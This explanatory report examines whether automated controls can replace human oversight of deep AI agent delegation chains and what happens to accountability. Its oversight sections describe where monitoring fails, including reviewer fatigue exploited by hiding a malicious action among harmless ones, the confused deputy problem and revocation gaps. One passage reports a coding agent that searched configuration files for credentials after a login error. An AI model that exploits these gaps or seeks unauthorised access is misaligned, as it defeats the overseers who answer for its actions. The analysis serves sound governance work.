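# Can automated controls replace human oversight in deep delegation chains, and what does it cost in accountability?

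## Delegation chains, human oversight and accountability

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems, such as by searching the web, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Many agents can also delegate part of a task to another agent. When the second agent delegates part of its work in turn, this forms a delegation chain, which runs from a person or organisation (the principal) through successive agents to the one that finally acts.

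Firms like delegation chains because nobody has to watch each step, but this also makes the chains hard to govern. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that people must remain accountable for what agents do, yet continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". At that scale, some checks won't happen unless software does them, and someone still has to answer for the outcome.

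### One task, four handoffs

An orchestrator is an agent that hands out parts of a task, and a sub-agent is an agent that receives one. One agent can fill both roles. A designer sometimes chooses the sub-agents beforehand. In other cases the orchestrator creates, or "spawns", them while it works, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. When this happens, nobody knows at the outset how many agents will take part.

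In a hypothetical delegation chain, an office manager tells a restocking agent to bring the supply room back to its usual levels, spend no more than $2,000 and buy from reputable suppliers. The restocking agent checks the inventory and passes a list of what is missing to a sourcing agent. The sourcing agent compares suppliers on price and delivery time, picks one and has a negotiating agent bargain with it. Once the negotiating agent has a price, it passes the terms to an ordering agent, which places the order and pays.

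The depth of an action is the number of handoffs between the principal and the agent that performs it. The manager's instruction to the restocking agent is the first handoff, so the payment happens at depth 4. The manager has typed one sentence and, unless the system reports more, will not learn which supplier the firm paid until the boxes arrive.

The harm an agent in this chain could do depends on its action-space, IMDA's term for the tools and permissions it has, and on its autonomy, meaning how far it chooses its own steps. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. A sourcing agent that plans freely but can only read price lists poses less financial risk than a tightly scripted ordering agent with the company card.

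### Length, breadth and feedback

People call a delegation chain "deep" for different reasons, but strictly, depth is the number of handoffs. Every handoff restates the task, and each restatement has to preserve the manager's condition about reputable suppliers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. Current models comply with any instruction that does not trigger a safety rule, so each agent in a long chain can pass on a small misreading of intent, acting as what the paper calls "an unthinking router". Agents can also pass on plain errors. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory number, and later agents rely on it and reorder far too much or too little.

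Breadth is the number of sub-agents under one orchestrator. If each agent in the office example handed work to three others instead of one, the chain would still be four handoffs long, but there would be 27 agents at depth 4. Tomašev and colleagues compare breadth to span of control, the number of workers a manager can effectively supervise. They think it is crucial to find out how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

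Delegation chains can also contain feedback loops, in which work returns to an earlier agent. If the negotiating agent fails to get a price, it returns the job to the sourcing agent, which picks another supplier, and the cycle repeats. Tomašev and colleagues foresee tasks bouncing between barely qualified agents and suggest cooling-off periods and rising fees to reduce this. The six cyber agencies describe a worse case, in which a small flaw in the orchestration makes agents replan and hand off vague subtasks until the system strains, parts of it fail, and agents downstream accept made-up outputs as true. When a chain contains loops, nobody can say beforehand how many actions a task will take, so anyone who promises to review those actions can't know how many there will be.

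Real systems mix length and breadth. A sequential design, where one agent's output is the next agent's input, mostly adds length, while a supervisor design, where one agent oversees several specialists, adds breadth.

### Forms of human oversight

Under per-action review, a person approves or refuses each action before it happens. The office manager would have to approve every message to a supplier, then the order, then the payment. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code long worked this way by default, asking for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people then tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is called approval fatigue, and it is one reason to doubt that per-action review can keep up as chains deepen.

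With review by exception, a manager doesn't have to approve most actions. A rule or a program selects certain actions, such as payments above $500, and only those wait for a decision. This works only if the rule selects the right actions. Under the $500 rule, four payments of $450 would go through without anyone seeing them.

A person can also monitor the chain while it runs, with the power to stop it. Practitioners often describe this person as "on the loop", and someone who approves actions beforehand as "in the loop". Agents do not need the monitor's approval to act, and they work fast enough that they may cause harm before the monitor notices a problem and stops them.

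Or people can set the rules in advance and not intervene during the run. The firm sets a budget, a list of approved suppliers and a ban on contracts longer than a month, and the agents work within those limits. Someone may review a sample of the results afterwards.

Organisations combine these forms. Dayos, a Singapore company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. These percentages do not measure how many mistakes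 got through.

### Kinds of automated control

An automated control is software that limits, checks, blocks, records or reverses an agent's actions without a person deciding the case. The main kinds are these:

- A hard limit makes an action impossible: if the company card has a $2,000 cap, no agent in the chain can spend $2,001.
- A model-based check has an AI model judge whether an action is acceptable, for instance whether an order for forty chairs fits a request to restock the supply room.
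- Permission attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on only a part of the authority it holds, so that the ordering agent might receive the right to pay one supplier one sum.
- An attestation is a signed statement by one agent about what another agent did, which lets the sourcing agent rely on the negotiating agent's report of the payment.
- A log records which agent handed what to whom and what each one then did.
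- A circuit breaker cancels credentials, along the whole chain if necessary, when monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour.
- A rollback returns a system to an earlier state, which works better for a database entry than for a payment to a fraudster.

An instruction such as "Spend no more than $2,000", typed into a prompt, is a request to a language model rather than a hard limit, and IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" such guardrails. The cap on the card holds whatever the model does. But a hard limit has to be defined precisely. The firm can enforce a list of approved suppliers this way, but to enforce "reputable" it must either turn the word into a list or leave the judgement to a model.

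### What accountability consists of

Oversight takes place before or during an action, while accountability mostly comes afterwards and requires somebody to answer to. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens gives a much-cited definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, an auditor, a court or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". Bovens had European officials in mind, but the definition also fits firms fairly well.

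Bovens holds that without the possibility of consequences there is only "non-committal provision of information". He also says transparency is not enough, since no particular forum has to examine an open record. A firm could log every step its agents take and still be accountable to no one.

The definition gives three parts of accountability: explaining, being judged, and bearing consequences. Bovens includes the fourth, putting things right, under consequences. He prefers that word to "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, are still good at securing redress. Repair should be considered separately because the party that repairs the damage may not be the one penalized for the mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on agents that work with little supervision, also includes repair and recourse among the things a deployer must provide for,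 alongside checkpoints and independent validation. A system that leaves them vague can be "technically observable without becoming answerable".

Suppose the ordering agent pays $1,900 to a sham supplier. Explaining means that someone can tell the finance director which agent chose the supplier, on what information and under whose authority. Being judged means that the director, or later an auditor or a court, decides whether the manager should have set tighter rules or the agent's vendor should have built better checks. The consequences might be a reprimand or a lost contract. Putting things right means recovering the money and obtaining the paper that was ordered.

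A delegation chain makes an agent's actions harder to explain. The cyber agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to a firm's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, and the resulting logs look legitimate. Records that show only the final action would help little. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu therefore call for records of what authority an agent asserted and under what conditions, so that an investigator can trace each grant back to the principal. In their account, an automated system has only the authority that a principal has granted it.

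Consequences raise a different problem because they may not influence an AI system's decisions as they do a person's. A scientist who runs a computing job knows that a bad decision may count against them later, so they take more care beforehand. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that when an AI system makes a bad decision, the response happens "around the system", outside the process that selected the action. If that is right, the actor in Bovens's sense has to be a person or an organisation somewhere along the chain. The debate over responsibility gaps, harms for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility, is about whether there always is such an actor.

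### Who should do the checking

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want a person to verify consequential actions before they happen, but their central claim is that overseeing agents erodes the skills that oversight needs. They propose supporting the overseer with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors that test whether reviewers are still reading. Much of this comes from research on older kinds of automation, and they call for more testing on agents. The six cyber agencies also want a person's approval, in addition to agreement among several agents, for actions "where the cost of error is high" (guidance quoted in Cybersecurity Dive), such as deleting critical records.

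Anthropic makes the best-known case that software already checks better than people. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands, while a model-based check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. However, the company was explaining a change to its own product, and the testers were reviewing a coding agent's commands, which is a different task from approving a payment at depth 4. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Others object to human approval because it is slow. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, calling a human in the loop "just too slow" against attacks by AI agents. He was talking about cyber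 defence, where a breach can take thirty seconds, whereas an order for office supplies can usually wait for approval.

A third camp would have people set the rules and answer for them, while machines make the individual decisions. Emre Kazim, co-founder of Holistic AI, which sells software for governing AI, made this case in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). Independent AI systems would watch the agents and escalate serious risks, while people would design the arrangement and answer for the outcomes when it fails. Accountability, he writes, "moves up the stack". Kazim has a commercial interest in this, but his argument does not depend on it. The argument does assume that the people at the top can foresee enough to write good rules, and that a forum will hold them to the results. Tomašev and colleagues try to build the second condition into the chain through "liability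 firebreaks". At these preset points, an agent must either take on full liability for everything downstream or stop and get fresh authority from the human principal. In practice, the company behind the agent would presumably take on that liability.

The most restrictive answer is that nobody should deploy a chain too deep to oversee. The six cyber agencies come closest to this position. They tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give it broad or unrestricted access, and they note that operators cannot always see extended delegation chains. But they restrict deployment by risk and set no limit on the number of handoffs. A chain of four agents buying printer paper may therefore be acceptable, while a single agent with access to the payroll is not. This approach depends on a task staying as harmless as it looked at the start. The agencies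 evidently doubt that it always will, because they also want mechanisms to stop agents from drifting into riskier work. For example, a restocking agent might commit the organisation to a three-year supply contract to get a lower price per box.

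## Formal arguments that human review runs out as chains deepen

Part of the case against human review is arithmetic, which readers can examine without evidence of how real agents behave. The four most important arguments concern the number of actions, the number of agents one person can attend to, the meaning lost at each handoff, and the limits of a reviewer's attention. Each depends on a few quantities, such as the time a review takes or the error rate of a handoff, that people have mostly had to assume for delegation chains.

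### Counting the actions

Suppose an orchestrator has five sub-agents, each of them has five of its own, and so on for four levels below the orchestrator. That makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 sub-agents. If each takes 40 actions, there are 31,200 actions to review. Spending 30 seconds on each action would take 260 hours, or 32.5 eight-hour working days.

| Levels below the orchestrator | Sub-agents | Actions | Time to review all | Time to review 1% |
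|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1,200 | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 155 | 6,200 | 6.5 days | 31 minutes |
| 4 | 780 | 31,200 | 32.5 days | 2.6 hours |
| 5 | 3,905 | 156,200 | 163 days | 13 hours |
| 6 | 19,530 | 781,200 | 814 days | 8.1 days |

In a chain four levels deep, a person could review 1 per cent of actions in 2.6 hours. Each level multiplies the number of actions by roughly five, so reviewing the same share at six levels would take about eight days of work. To keep the job at 2.6 hours, the firm would have to cut the share to 0.04 per cent, or one action in 2,500. A firm therefore can't set a review percentage once and keep it as its chains grow.

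*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the same argument about legal responsibility. Agents act faster and in greater volume than the person who answers for them can supervise. This already causes strain when one person oversees one agent, and the problem becomes acute when a few people answer for many agents. The paper also cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who found the problem worst where a task is easy to perform and hard to verify. Thirty seconds is too short to review such a task, because a reviewer can read a purchase order in that time but can't find out whether the supplier exists.

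The example exaggerates in other ways, though. Its numbers grow quickly because each agent has several sub-agents. If each had only one, four levels would produce 160 actions and 80 minutes of review. The example also gives every new agent 40 new actions, whereas a deeper chain may just divide the same job into smaller pieces.

Recorded runs are much smaller too. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) counted the handoffs between agents in 1,012 runs of five multi-agent frameworks. The median run had between 4 and 17 handoffs, depending on the framework, and the largest had 91. These are totals per run, so the chains themselves may have been shallow. A person could have read every handoff in most of those runs, though perhaps not every action.

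### How many agents one person can attend to

The count treats review as work that can wait, but someone who supervises a chain while it runs may have many agents needing attention at once. Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time, which they call the "fan-out".

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time a person needs to deal with the robot before leaving it alone again. The person therefore spends a share IE / (IE + NT) of their time on each robot, and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

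FO = (IE + NT) / IE

A robot that runs alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention gives a fan-out of six, meaning one person can handle six such robots. Per-action review makes fan-out very small because an agent can run unattended only until its next action. If an agent works for 15 seconds and then waits 30 seconds for approval, one person can handle one and a half agents. One person could supervise all 780 sub-agents in 30-second visits only if each could run safely alone for about six and a half hours.

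Even these figures are probably too high. The formula was meant to predict an upper bound for identical vehicles that work independently, as Cummings and Mitchell note in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, but agents in a chain depend on one another. If the sourcing agent in the office example picks a sham supplier, the negotiating and ordering agents go wrong too, and all three need attention at once. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

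*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) adds a human source of error by distinguishing how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The less accurately operators judged how long a robot could manage alone, the further the number they could handle fell below the theoretical limit.

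Neglect time is harder to define for an AI agent. Olsen and Goodrich measure it by a drop in performance, which they acknowledge can mislead, as when a robot speeds towards its target but into a dead end. An AI agent may look just as productive when it is about to pay a fraudster. A more useful measure for oversight would be how long an agent stays within its authority when nobody is watching.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that more capable agents will need less human attention. In its mathematical model, several agents put questions to a person who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. An agent can ask or try to find the answer itself. If it has plenty of other work to do while it waits, it loses less time by asking early, so it may ask sooner. Giving agents more independent work can therefore increase the demand on the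 person.

### Loss that compounds at each handoff

A manager could escape both limits by reviewing only what happens at the top, if the agents at the bottom do what the manager approved. According to the argument from compounding loss, they do so less and less as the chain gets longer.

Economists made this argument about firms long before anyone applied it to software. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used it to explain why firms do not grow forever. In his model, as set out in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), control is the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If *a* is the same at every level, a firm with *n* levels carries out a fraction *a*^(*n*−1) of what the top manager intends. With 95 per cent control at each step,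 a firm with five levels carries out about 81 per cent.

According to Williamson, instructions lose detail on the way down and reports lose detail on the way up. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person reproduced a text or drawing from the previous person's version. In one, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat after eighteen copies.

Firm size is limited because each new level increases total wages faster than output. If each manager has *s* subordinates, another level multiplies the number of production workers by *s* but useful output by only *a* × *s*, so at some point another level loses money. This limit may be much weaker for AI agents, which can cost very little to add, so a firm could keep extending a chain long after control had become poor.

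Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the idea to agents. If each handoff loses a share *e* of the principal's intent, the share lost after *k* handoffs is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

If each handoff loses 3 per cent of the remaining intent, a chain loses 14.1 per cent after five handoffs and 26.3 per cent after ten. The 3 per cent is an illustration, and Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual. The result depends heavily on this rate, since ten handoffs would lose less than a tenth of the intent at 1 per cent each and about two thirds at 10 per cent.

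He's data offer a rough check. Annotators had already marked the runs for coordination failures, and He used the number of handoffs in each run to estimate that a single brief goes off target 6.1 per cent of the time. At that rate the formula gives a loss of 27 per cent after five handoffs and 47 per cent after ten, nearly double the illustrative figures. However, the evidence that failures rise with the number of handoffs comes mostly from one framework. He also thinks the estimate is too pessimistic, partly because a run that goes wrong tends to loop and so records extra handoffs.

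Reports going up the chain may lose more. He looked at 550 searches in which a research agent got back a single result, and the agent's next turn carried that result forward only 57 per cent of the time. He treats this as the loss from one round of summarising. That seems to overstate the loss, since some search results are useless and an agent should drop them. Still, a person at the top of a deep chain reads summaries of summaries, so a suspicious detail that an agent noticed lower down reaches them only if every summary includes it.

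The formula also assumes that every handoff loses the same share of intent, independently of the others, and that nobody downstream corrects the losses. It measures lost intent rather than harm, so an order for the wrong shade of paper and a payment to a criminal both count as departures from what the manager wanted.

### Attention that runs down

The arguments so far assume that a person who reviews an action will review it properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents outpace their overseers and review becomes superficial, and warns that this can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it. If reviewers pay less attention as they review more actions, requiring more reviews could even make a system less safe.

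*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as reviews accumulate. Turan labelled 125 actions of the kind a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A guard, made up of fixed rules and a language model, scored each action for risk. Actions above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. The reviewer made no errors for a set number of reviews. After that, each review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

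Sending too few actions to the reviewer lets danger through the guard, while sending too many wears the reviewer out. The safest policy was in between:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
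| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the decline by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the reviewer tired after 25 reviews and the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When the guard sent only 26 per cent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

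A large delegation chain would produce that kind of clutter without an attacker. Even Turan's most durable reviewer reaches the floor after 90 reviews. At 30 seconds per review, that is 45 minutes into the 32.5 days of work in the counting example.

But the fatigue curve is an assumption. Turan did not fit it to data from real people, and acknowledges that the advantage of partial review follows from it. The curve has no term for recovery, so the simulated reviewer does not improve with rest. It also overstates the accuracy of fresh reviewers, since real ones make mistakes. Turan's results don't favour abandoning review. The safest policy still sent about two thirds of the actions to a person, presumably partly because even the exhausted reviewer caught one dangerous action in five.

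Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, approaches the problem from the other side and asks how much review a given standard of quality requires. Let *q* be the share of outputs that an agent gets right unaided, *p* the share that must be right in the end, and *c* the share of errors that a reviewer catches in the outputs they check. Reviewing a share *r* of the outputs raises quality from *q* to *q* + (1 − *q*)*cr*. The smallest share that meets the target is therefore

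*r* = (*p* − *q*) / ((1 − *q*)*c*)

In Azevedo's worked case, the agent is right 55 per cent of the time, the target is 80 per cent and the reviewer catches 65 per cent of errors. The formula gives 0.25 / 0.2925, so someone has to review at least 85 per cent of the outputs. Reviewing everything would raise quality only to 84 per cent, so a firm that wanted 90 per cent would need a better agent, a better reviewer or a different division of the task.

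The 85 per cent figure depends heavily on how weak the agent is. An agent that is right 75 per cent of the time needs review of only 31 per cent of its outputs, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time meets the target without review. In the counting example, though, checking even 31 per cent of the actions would take ten working days. In Azevedo's model, an agent that receives faulty inputs also does worse work, so agents further down the chain need more correction.

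Azevedo holds the reviewer's catch rate fixed, whereas Turan argues that it falls. In the worked case, a reviewer who catches fewer than 56 per cent of errors cannot reach the target even by reviewing everything. The firm would need most outputs reviewed, and on Turan's account the reviewing itself could push the catch rate below that level. This applies to human reviewers, but Azevedo's reviewer can also be a program, which doesn't get tired in Turan's sense.

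Azevedo also describes "masking", in which review makes an agent look more competent than it is. If an agent is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer fixes 70 per cent of its errors, the finished work is right 90 per cent of the time, and anyone who judges the agent by that work alone will overrate it by 35 per cent. A manager might reasonably respond by cutting back on review, and quality would fall. In a simulated chain of five layers, the ratio of apparent to real competence rose from 1.77 at the first layer to 2.20 at the last. Azevedo proposes recording the quality of each agent's work both before and after correction.

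These results come from simulations that use the same assumptions as the theory, apart from one partly reconstructed software workflow. Azevedo describes the simulations as checks of the model's internal consistency and lists the fixed catch rate among the model's limits. The masking effect is more reliable than the numbers because it requires only a reviewer who corrects errors and a manager who sees only the corrected work.

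### Reviewing plans and exceptions

All four arguments are strongest against per-action review and much weaker against review of plans. In the counting example, the manager could approve the orchestrator's plan and the plans of the five sub-agents directly below it. At ten minutes each, this would take an hour, even if the chain had six levels. But agents further down work from restatements of the plan, so the compounding argument applies in full unless something holds them to the original.

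A weaker form of review by exception also remains possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that effective control does not require a person to check every action. A reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Automated checks and limited permissions can help by directing the reviewer to the decisions that matter most.

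Darapaneni and colleagues put this choice into a formula. Let *a* be the share of actions that go ahead without review, *R* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *b* the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is

*R*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *ba*)

When *h* is smaller than *R*, this cost can be lowest between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, at *a* = (*R* − *h*) / (2*bh*). With *b* at 1.5 and an expected harm of 0.3 times the cost of a review, it's best to leave about 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. That share drops to 8 per cent if the expected harm rises to 0.8 times the cost of a review, and if the harm exceeds the cost of a review, a person should review every action. A firm would therefore set a different share for each type of action. Darapaneni and colleagues admit that nobody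 has estimated these quantities for a real deployment. The formula also treats every review as equally good, however many the reviewer has already done.

The counting argument also applies when people review only exceptions, because a program has to pick them. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions. That makes about 312 false alarms with four levels and about 7,800 with six, which would take the eight days of review shown in the first table. To keep the reviewer's workload steady, the false alarm rate would have to fall about as fast as the number of actions grows, without the program missing more of the dangerous ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that an AI system that monitors agents is open to the same risks as those agents.

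### Correcting errors along the chain

Williamson assumed that nothing makes up for losses along the way. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller challenged this in 1980, arguing that good monitoring could shrink errors as a message travels. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject their view, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. This objection works if each person sees only the previous copy, as Bartlett's subjects did when their drawings of an owl turned into a cat, but not if people can check the original and correct the errors.

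Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested something close to this with language models. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. A single agent played each game eight times and remembered everything. In the chain, eight agents each played once and left the next agent a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight agents, it had got about as far as the single agent had after four plays.

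Liu then let each agent write its note from the full record of all earlier games, rather than from only the last note and its own game. The notes were no longer than before, but the chain recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where it was largest. Telling agents to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. So most of the loss came from summarising summaries, which a designer can avoid. In the office example, the ordering agent would then read the manager's own sentence about reputable suppliers as well as the negotiating agent's version of it. But Liu's agents passed on what they had learned about a game, and a chain that passes on orders might behave differently. Somebody also has to keep the full record, which grows with the chain.

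Azevedo's model shows how much correction could matter. If each agent preserves 90 per cent of the quality it receives, and we ignore the model's allowance for outdated evidence, ten agents without correction would reduce quality to 35 per cent. If a check after each agent catches 65 per cent of errors, quality falls to 96.5 per cent after the first agent and levels off just below 95 per cent, however long the chain becomes. The simple compounding formula, which ignores the help that each check gives to later agents, would predict 70 per cent after ten agents.

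That result holds only if the checks make independent mistakes. If every agent and check runs on the same model, an error that gets past the first check may get past the rest.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, disagreed with Williamson. In their model, the loss of control depends on how supervision works. If workers can't tell when someone is monitoring them, the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the size of the firm. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this too, citing a mathematical refutation from 1981. Either way, the argument is about how hard people work, and it transfers poorly to AI agents. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an AI agent with no interests of its own can still depart from its principal's wishes, because its instructions were incomplete or it acted on information the principal never saw.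 Unannounced spot checks may find such errors, but there's little reason to expect them to deter an agent that has misunderstood.

### Limiting depth

Designers can avoid deep chains by limiting delegation. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a main agent can call sub-agents to look things up. The sub-agents have the same search tools as the main agent but lack the tool for calling another agent, so delegation cannot go beyond one level.

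The restriction did not obviously limit the system's performance. After training, it scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 43.4 for the model it was built from. Lan and colleagues report that this was the best result among models of similar size. They did not compare the system with a deeper version, so the scores don't show what a second level of delegation would have added.

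He's calculations suggest that extra depth might not add much. In his model, a single agent always keeps more findings than a tree of agents does, because every extra tier loses some. But a tree can shed some errors, because those in a sub-agent's working memory can disappear when the sub-agent finishes, while those in the main agent's memory stay. Balancing the two effects gives a best depth of two or three tiers, counting the main agent as the first. The best depth increases with the size of the task, but only by seven tiers as the task grows by fourteen orders of magnitude. If He's model is right, the very deep chains in the formal arguments would usually be bad engineering, even if no one had to review them.

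Capping depth does not limit the amount of work. An orchestrator with 780 sub-agents directly beneath it has only one level of delegation, but those sub-agents take the same 31,200 actions. A shallow chain can also hide the steps behind a result. In SearchSwarm, the main agent sees only each sub-agent's final report. Lan and colleagues therefore require sub-agents to cite a source for every important conclusion, and the main agent passes the citations on so that the user can check them.

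## What automated controls can guarantee along a chain, and what is lost at each handoff

Hard limits, such as a cap on delegation depth, work however long the chain becomes because they don't require anyone to judge a case correctly. The other controls depend on a detector detecting problems, an agent reporting truthfully, or a model judging well, and each handoff adds another chance for these to fail.

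### Authority that can only shrink

Under permission attenuation, an agent can pass on only authority that it holds. Tomašev and colleagues would apply this rule to individual operations, so that a sub-agent could be allowed to read certain rows of a database but not change them. For high-stakes systems, they would also make each permission expire when the task ends.

Induction shows what this guarantees in a long chain. Let *A*₀ be the set of actions the principal has authorised, and *A*ₖ the set of actions open to the agent at depth *k*.

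- The first agent gets its authority from the principal, so *A*₁ lies within *A*₀.
- Suppose *A*ₖ lies within *A*₀. The agent at depth *k* can pass on only what it holds, so *A*ₖ₊₁ lies within *A*ₖ, and therefore within *A*₀.

The last agent's authority stays within the first's whether the chain has four handoffs or four hundred. If the office manager never gave the restocking agent the right to sign a lease, the ordering agent can't sign one, even if every agent in between misread the task. The same is true if the chain branches, because the argument applies to each path separately.

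The proof assumes that software outside the agents enforces the rule, and that agents receive authority only through the chain. But agents sometimes find authority elsewhere. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a coding agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A key found there might give the agent access to a system that nobody in the chain had authorized it to use.

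Authority can also move sideways between agents. In the confused deputy problem, an agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. In the office example, the sourcing agent has no access to the company card but could ask the ordering agent to pay a supplier's deposit. The payment stays within the authority the manager gave the chain, so the induction still holds, but the firm has lost the separation it wanted between choosing a supplier and paying one. The suggested remedy is to check that the principal has sanctioned each privileged action, rather than checking only at the start of the task.

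### Dividing the budget

Attenuation keeps each agent's permissions within those of the agent above it, but it doesn't limit what the agents can do in total. Suppose a firm caps each agent's spending at $500, and each agent in a chain delegates to five others, which gives 625 agents at the fourth level. Every handoff obeys the rule because no agent has a higher cap than the agent above it, but the 625 agents can together spend $312,500.

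To limit total spending, the agents have to divide the money itself. What an agent spends, plus what it hands to its sub-agents, must not exceed what it received. A second induction then shows that the whole chain can't spend more than the principal's original budget. Dividing the money well is hard in practice, because an orchestrator can't know beforehand which sub-agent will need more, and an equal division of $2,000 among 625 agents gives each of them $3.20, too little to buy a printer cartridge.

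A shared account avoids this. All the agents draw on one card with a $2,000 limit, and the bank declines any payment that would take the total over the limit. The bank has to process the requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents may each see the same $500 remaining and both spend it.

Sharing a limit also has a drawback. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. No agent has a reason to limit its calls, so they use up the allowance early and all of them stall, including those that made few calls. This happens even though the limit works as designed. In the office, one agent might spend the shared budget on coffee and leave no money for another to buy paper.

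### Recording who acts for whom

When an agent asks a server to do something, it usually presents an access token, a piece of data that shows what the holder may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard from 2020 better known as RFC 8693, describes how a program can trade one token for another when it acts on someone's behalf. The new token names the person for whom the program acts, and a field called "act" names the program. If that program delegates in turn, the next token's "act" field contains the previous one, so the entries nest. In simplified form, the ordering agent's token would look like this:

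```
on behalf of: office manager
  acting now: ordering agent
    acted before: negotiating agent
      acted before: sourcing agent
        acted before: restocking agent
```

An investigator could read the whole chain from the token used to pay the sham supplier. But under the standard, servers decide on access by looking only at the person and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. A payment server that follows the standard would therefore not refuse an order on the grounds that a compromised agent appears two levels up.

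The standard also does not require each new token to carry less authority than the last. The server that issues the tokens decides this, so a firm can have a complete delegation record even if authority never narrows along the chain. The standard allows impersonation, where the new token names only the person. The log would then show that the office manager paid the supplier, without recording that an agent was involved.

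Even a complete record may not identify a culprit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three cases: the record is incomplete, nobody can pick out the decisive step, or no decisive step exists because many individually reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logs help with the first two.

### Cancelling authority while a chain runs

A firm that discovers a problem wants to withdraw authority from every agent below the fault in the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic circuit breaker that does this. A sudden drop in an agent's reputation score is enough to trigger it.

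This works only if the cancellation reaches every agent in time. Many tokens are self-contained, meaning that a server checks the signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer. Such a token keeps working after cancellation until it expires. Short lifetimes reduce the problem but require more frequent renewals. An agent that checked its permissions only at the start of a long task may also carry on after somebody has changed them.

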